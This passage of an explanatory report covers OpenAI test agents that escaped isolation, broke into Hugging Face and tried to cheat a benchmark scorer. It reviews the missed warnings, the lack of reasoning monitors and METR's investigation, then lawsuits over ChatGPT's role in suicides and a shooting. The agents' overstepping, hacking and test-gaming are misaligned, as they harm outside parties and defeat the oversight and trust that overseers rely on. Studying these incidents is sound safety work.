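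The agents had wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they found each answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

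OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack or notice it sooner. The table combines OpenAI's own account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems |
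| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using a message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
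| 19–21 July | A new alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents and announced it |

The worst of the attack happened between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. By late June, staff had enough information to suspect a serious problem, but it was spread across different people.

OpenAI also had a tool that could probably have caught the agents. The company used programs to read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

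OpenAI can reasonably argue that it has to test a model without some safeguards to learn what the model can do. If a model refuses to hack anything, its developers learn little about its hacking skill. But this doesn't justify leaving out monitoring, which lets staff see what a model is doing without making it less capable.

METR did not check whether the monitors would have worked. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

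Despite these limits, METR had much better access than most outside assessors. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, so METR could correct the common account of the motive.

OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. When another model reached the internet in September, the monitoring worked much faster, but the isolation had failed again.

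The incident may also have legal consequences. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and that other states had asked the company to preserve its records.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing to release it sooner. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

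Both sides could be right about what the conversations contained, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give a dangerous answer later. In a post about the limits of its safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. It also acknowledged that the safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This weakens the argument that users are to blame for getting round them, since a distressed person can do so just by continuing to talk.

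Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

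If the states argue that OpenAI misled the public, they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The most important evidence would then be what the company knew about the risks when it described the product as safe, so internal test results and launch reviews could matter more than any user's medical history. The lawsuits may also make such documents public, as New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta did.

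After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, the family of a badly injured girl sued OpenAI for failing to tell the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT (Taipei Times (2026)). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the killer's account in 2025, and that some employees had wanted to alert the police. Company leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the activity hadn't met its threshold for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent threat. It later said it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

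The system for finding dangerous users worked in this case, and the disagreement was about what to do next. A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would catch more real threats, but it would also send officers to people writing fiction or venting anger. Knowing about the shooting makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. A fairer test of the old threshold would be how many of all the users whose accounts came close to it went on to hurt someone.

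### Disputed causes and uncounted harm

Lawsuits involve people whose families found the conversations, connected them to what happened and could get a lawyer, while surveys can reach people who never complained. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 47.1% of whom reported at least one chatbot-related harm. About one in seven (14.7%) said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

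If that is roughly accurate, the lawsuits cover a tiny fraction of the problem. But the researchers had to rely on what teenagers remembered, and may have had no transcripts to check. Teenagers might describe a clumsy reply as encouragement or fail to recognise a subtly harmful one.

Even a reliable count of bad conversations would not show how much harm they caused. A separate study in the same review followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI chatbots. So if heavy users are more suicidal than other people, part of the reason will be that unhappy people use chatbots more. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar users just before and after a company strengthens its safeguards, but they would need the company's data.

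Successful prevention is at least as hard to count. The Irish Examiner reports that Meta said it had contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented, if any, and the figure doesn't show how many threats Meta missed.

Comparing companies is also difficult because some look for harm much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI searched its users' conversations for signs of suicidal planning and published a figure of more than a million people, which critics have quoted ever since. A company that never searched would have no such figure to publish, even if its chatbot did more harm.
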